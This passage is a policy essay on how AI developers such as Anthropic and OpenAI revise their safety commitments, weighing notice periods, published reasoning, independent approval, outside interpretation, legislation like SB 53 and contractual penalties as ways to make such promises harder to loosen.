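If a company can rewrite a promise overnight, the promise is only as reliable as the company's current intentions. METR asked in 2023 that developers not change their policies in a "rushed or opaque way". A company can follow that advice by giving notice of a change, publishing its reasons or getting someone else's approval.

Anthropic's rule on notice has become slightly weaker. In 2023 and 2025, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. It now promises to publish them "prior to or on" the day they do, so it no longer has to give any notice. This matters because Anthropic has changed important definitions in quick succession, revising its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July wording, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI has made research dramatically faster than it would otherwise have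 been but other factors have kept overall progress steady. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway improvement and had been hard to define. The new wording may be a fair clarification, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross, and Anthropic's roadmap describes such automation as plausible by early 2027.

With six months' notice, the July wording would not have applied until January 2027. A sensible rule would let a company tighten its policy immediately but require it to wait before loosening the policy, much as Clayton and Schaab's central bank may change its target only one period ahead. Because developers train new models so often, the company could also apply a looser rule only to models whose training had not yet begun. The company would sometimes have to follow a bad rule for a few more months. It could also defeat the purpose of the notice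 period by loosening a promise years early, when few people were paying attention.

Publishing reasons is easier, and it lets outsiders argue with the company. Anthropic used a full paragraph of its log to explain why it excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard in 2025, which is enough to test the reasoning. It explained the narrower weapons threshold of May 2026 in a single phrase. A more useful rule would require the company to say whether any current or planned model would have crossed the old threshold but wouldn't cross the new one.

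Approval is the strongest of these checks if the approver is independent. Anthropic's board approves changes to the RSP, but the company only has to consult the Trust about them. Since April 2026, the Trust has also had to approve the outside reviewers of Risk Reports. A veto over policy changes might not have saved the pause commitment, since even some of Anthropic's critics thought the company was right to drop it. But the Trust could have used a veto to require a smaller promise in its place.

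A company can also change what a promise means without amending it. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer would decide how to read any unintentionally ambiguous passage, and the company would try to clarify the text in the next update. OpenAI interpreted its own policy in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Notice periods and vetoes will therefore achieve little unless someone outside the company can also rule on what the text means.

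### Putting the law behind a promise

A safety commitment is harder to drop when it is law, because a company's board can quickly withdraw its own policy but can't repeal a statute. A law can also bind the company's domestic rivals, which reduces its fear of falling behind. Officials can demand evidence that competitors would never show each other. In his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky argued that if-then commitments would eventually need outside auditors, regulation and probably international coordination. He thought that in about two years companies might have tested the practices well enough for regulators to use them.

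That time has passed, and the laws that exist mostly leave the demanding parts to the companies. SB 53 enforces the framework a company designates, but the company can revise it. When OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators, it said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond current legal requirements. The promises that would be hardest to keep therefore often have the least legal force.

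Legislators could change this by setting minimum requirements for what a framework contains, or by requiring companies to give notice before loosening one. But a national law can't bind every foreign developer, and the minimum that legislators can pass may be well below what the most careful companies had promised voluntarily.

Han and colleagues suggest that developers could use contracts to enforce safety agreements without waiting for extensive new legal machinery. A single company could agree to pay an independent foundation a very large sum if it removed its pause commitment, or if it used an escape clause without the promised delay. This would add a penalty that the existing clauses lack, and a court could enforce it. The company would have to choose the other party carefully, because that party could agree to waive the contract, and an investor or a customer waiting for the next model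 would have a strong incentive to do so.
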